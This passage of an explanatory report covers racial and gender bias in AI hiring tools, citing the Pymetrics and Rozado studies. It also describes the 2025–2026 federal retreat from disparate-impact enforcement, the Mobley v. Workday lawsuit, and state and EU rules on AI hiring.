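| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 |

Bommasani and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison, because federal guidelines look at one job at a time. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns could cancel out in the total, even though Black applicants for finance jobs would still be at a disadvantage.

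The researchers also examined each position separately. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants, after allowing for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions. Of all Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one position with an adverse impact on their group. If the tools had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black job seekers and 29,300 more from Asian job seekers would have gone forward.

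The true extent of the adverse impact may be greater, since most applicants didn't state their race and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 people from a group. But adverse impact doesn't establish illegal discrimination. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and couldn't tell whether a fairer tool would have served the employers equally well. Many of the applicants also lived outside the United States. Stanford HAI's summary goes too far in saying the tools "increase racial bias", because the study didn't compare them with people judging the same applicants.

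The Pymetrics models and the language models Rozado tested illustrate different legal problems. In Rozado's experiments, the files were equal and the labels changed the choices, which resembles disparate treatment. The Pymetrics models received no names, so their uneven results fall under disparate impact, and hiding names would not change them.

The study also found a harm that neither view of fairness accounts for well. Of people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, more than expected if the decisions were independent. A tool can apply the same standard to everyone and treat every group equally, yet still fail to recommend the same people wherever employers use it.

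### The federal retreat

Disparate impact has been part of American employment law since *Griggs*, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. That provision hasn't changed, but the federal government has been less willing to enforce it since April 2025.

That month President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact enforcement, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, also deleted its guidance on checking AI hiring tools for adverse impact, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.

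In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the doctrine was constitutional as the commission applied it. On June 9 the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the government on legal questions, found the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. The Justice Department says employers may use aptitude tests, SAT scores and criminal-background checks, even when the results are unequal, as long as the practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. A plaintiff must show that the specific practice caused the gap and identify an equally effective alternative that would produce a smaller one.

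This makes such cases harder to win. Under the text of Title VII, the employer must show that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff needs to show an alternative only if the employer succeeds. But the opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, so judges can reject it and private plaintiffs can still sue.

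The opinion also leaves some room for liability. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell quotes a passage under which "arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness" can still be illegal. A preference for women's names seems to fit that description. An employer would probably reply that the relevant practice is the use of the model as a whole, which also takes qualifications into account.

More steps followed over the summer and fall:

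- On June 30 the EEOC rescinded two documents nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).
- In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, notes that the EEOC has required them since 1966.
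- In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reports.

The guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule may be rescinded next. The EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but that none had appeared when the firm wrote. Withdrawal would remove the official benchmark, but people could still sue. Employers must decide whether to keep testing for a kind of bias that the federal government no longer pursues, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

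### The argument over disparate impact

Critics say that the threat of liability causes discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel, quoted in CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*, says this threat "tends to incent — and even coerce — employers to make race-based decisions". If one group passes a good test less often, defending the test may take years and expensive experts, so the cheapest solution may be to adjust the results by race. The city of New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had scored high enough. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who had done well. An AI vendor faces similar pressure while it builds a model. Pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each of its models in advance, which requires paying attention to race. Critics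 add that gaps between groups can have many causes outside an employer's control, so a gap is poor evidence that the employer did anything wrong.

Supporters reply that the law forbids only unjustified gaps. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that an employer may keep a demanding test if it measures what the job requires and no fairer alternative exists. The doctrine led employers to drop arbitrary height rules and needless degree requirements, and it protects every race and both sexes. In 2021 the EEOC used it to win relief for women a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work. Burrows thinks the doctrine matters even more for AI, because a system may reject people for reasons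 the employer can't explain. Intent can't be proved in such cases, but a court can still ask whether the tool measures anything relevant.

The critics' argument is strongest when a test is valid but its results differ between groups, because the employer then has to choose between an expensive defense and an unstated quota. The supporters' argument is strongest for tools that nobody has validated, which probably includes many uses of general-purpose chatbots. Rozado's finding gives the critics little support, because an employer can remove a preference for women's names by hiding the names, without setting a target for either sex.

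### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case on AI hiring tools is a private lawsuit, so it doesn't depend on the EEOC. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruiting software, in 2023. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software, and he says every application failed. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one Workday tool that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. Lin answered that software can take part in a decision even if it can't reject people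 by itself. When Workday speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, she replied that widespread discrimination, if it occurred, was no reason to keep them uninformed.

On June 22, 2026, Lin also let claims under California law proceed, including those of applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly broke the law from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that she allowed a claim that the software penalizes signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in a work history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology assesses only qualifications.

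The court hasn't decided whether the tools discriminate. It has granted only preliminary certification, which mainly lets other applicants receive notice and join the case. But the rulings establish that a vendor may be legally responsible for its software, along with the employers that use it. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is also a limited obstacle here, since it concerns Title VII and the age claim comes under a different law.

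Few other applicants have sued. Experts quoted by Claims Journal suggest that many don't know when an employer has used AI, and that such cases are complicated.

### State rules

States have been filling part of the gap. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Because the law covers effects, an applicant doesn't have to prove intent. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in these decisions.

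California's rules on automated decisions at work took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They also make testing for bias relevant to an employer's defense, so employers there have a reason to keep auditing their systems regardless of what the EEOC does.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that requires reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in lending, housing, education and health care as well as jobs. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to revise it, so the 2024 text is an unreliable guide to what the state now requires.

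New York City acted first, passing a law in 2021 that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Bommasani and colleagues describe two weaknesses in the law. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that it doesn't apply to them, and the city's instructions appear to let a vendor merge data from many employers and jobs. Pymetrics would have passed such an audit on race.

### The European Union

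The EU's AI Act classifies AI for recruitment, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, along with AI for many of the other areas in Rozado's test, including university admissions, credit, asylum and emergency triage. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and make human oversight possible. Employers must assign competent people to that oversight and tell workers about the system.

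These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the date for hiring systems has reportedly moved to December 2027.

Ordinary European equality law applies in the meantime. It forbids direct and indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. It also allows limited corrective justice. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a rule that favored equally qualified women for promotion to public posts where women were underrepresented, provided the employer considered each man's case individually and could still choose him. A model that breaks ties in women's favor differs from that rule, though it may look similar, because nobody has adopted its preference as a policy, limited it to jobs with few women, or ensured that the losing man's case is considered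 individually.
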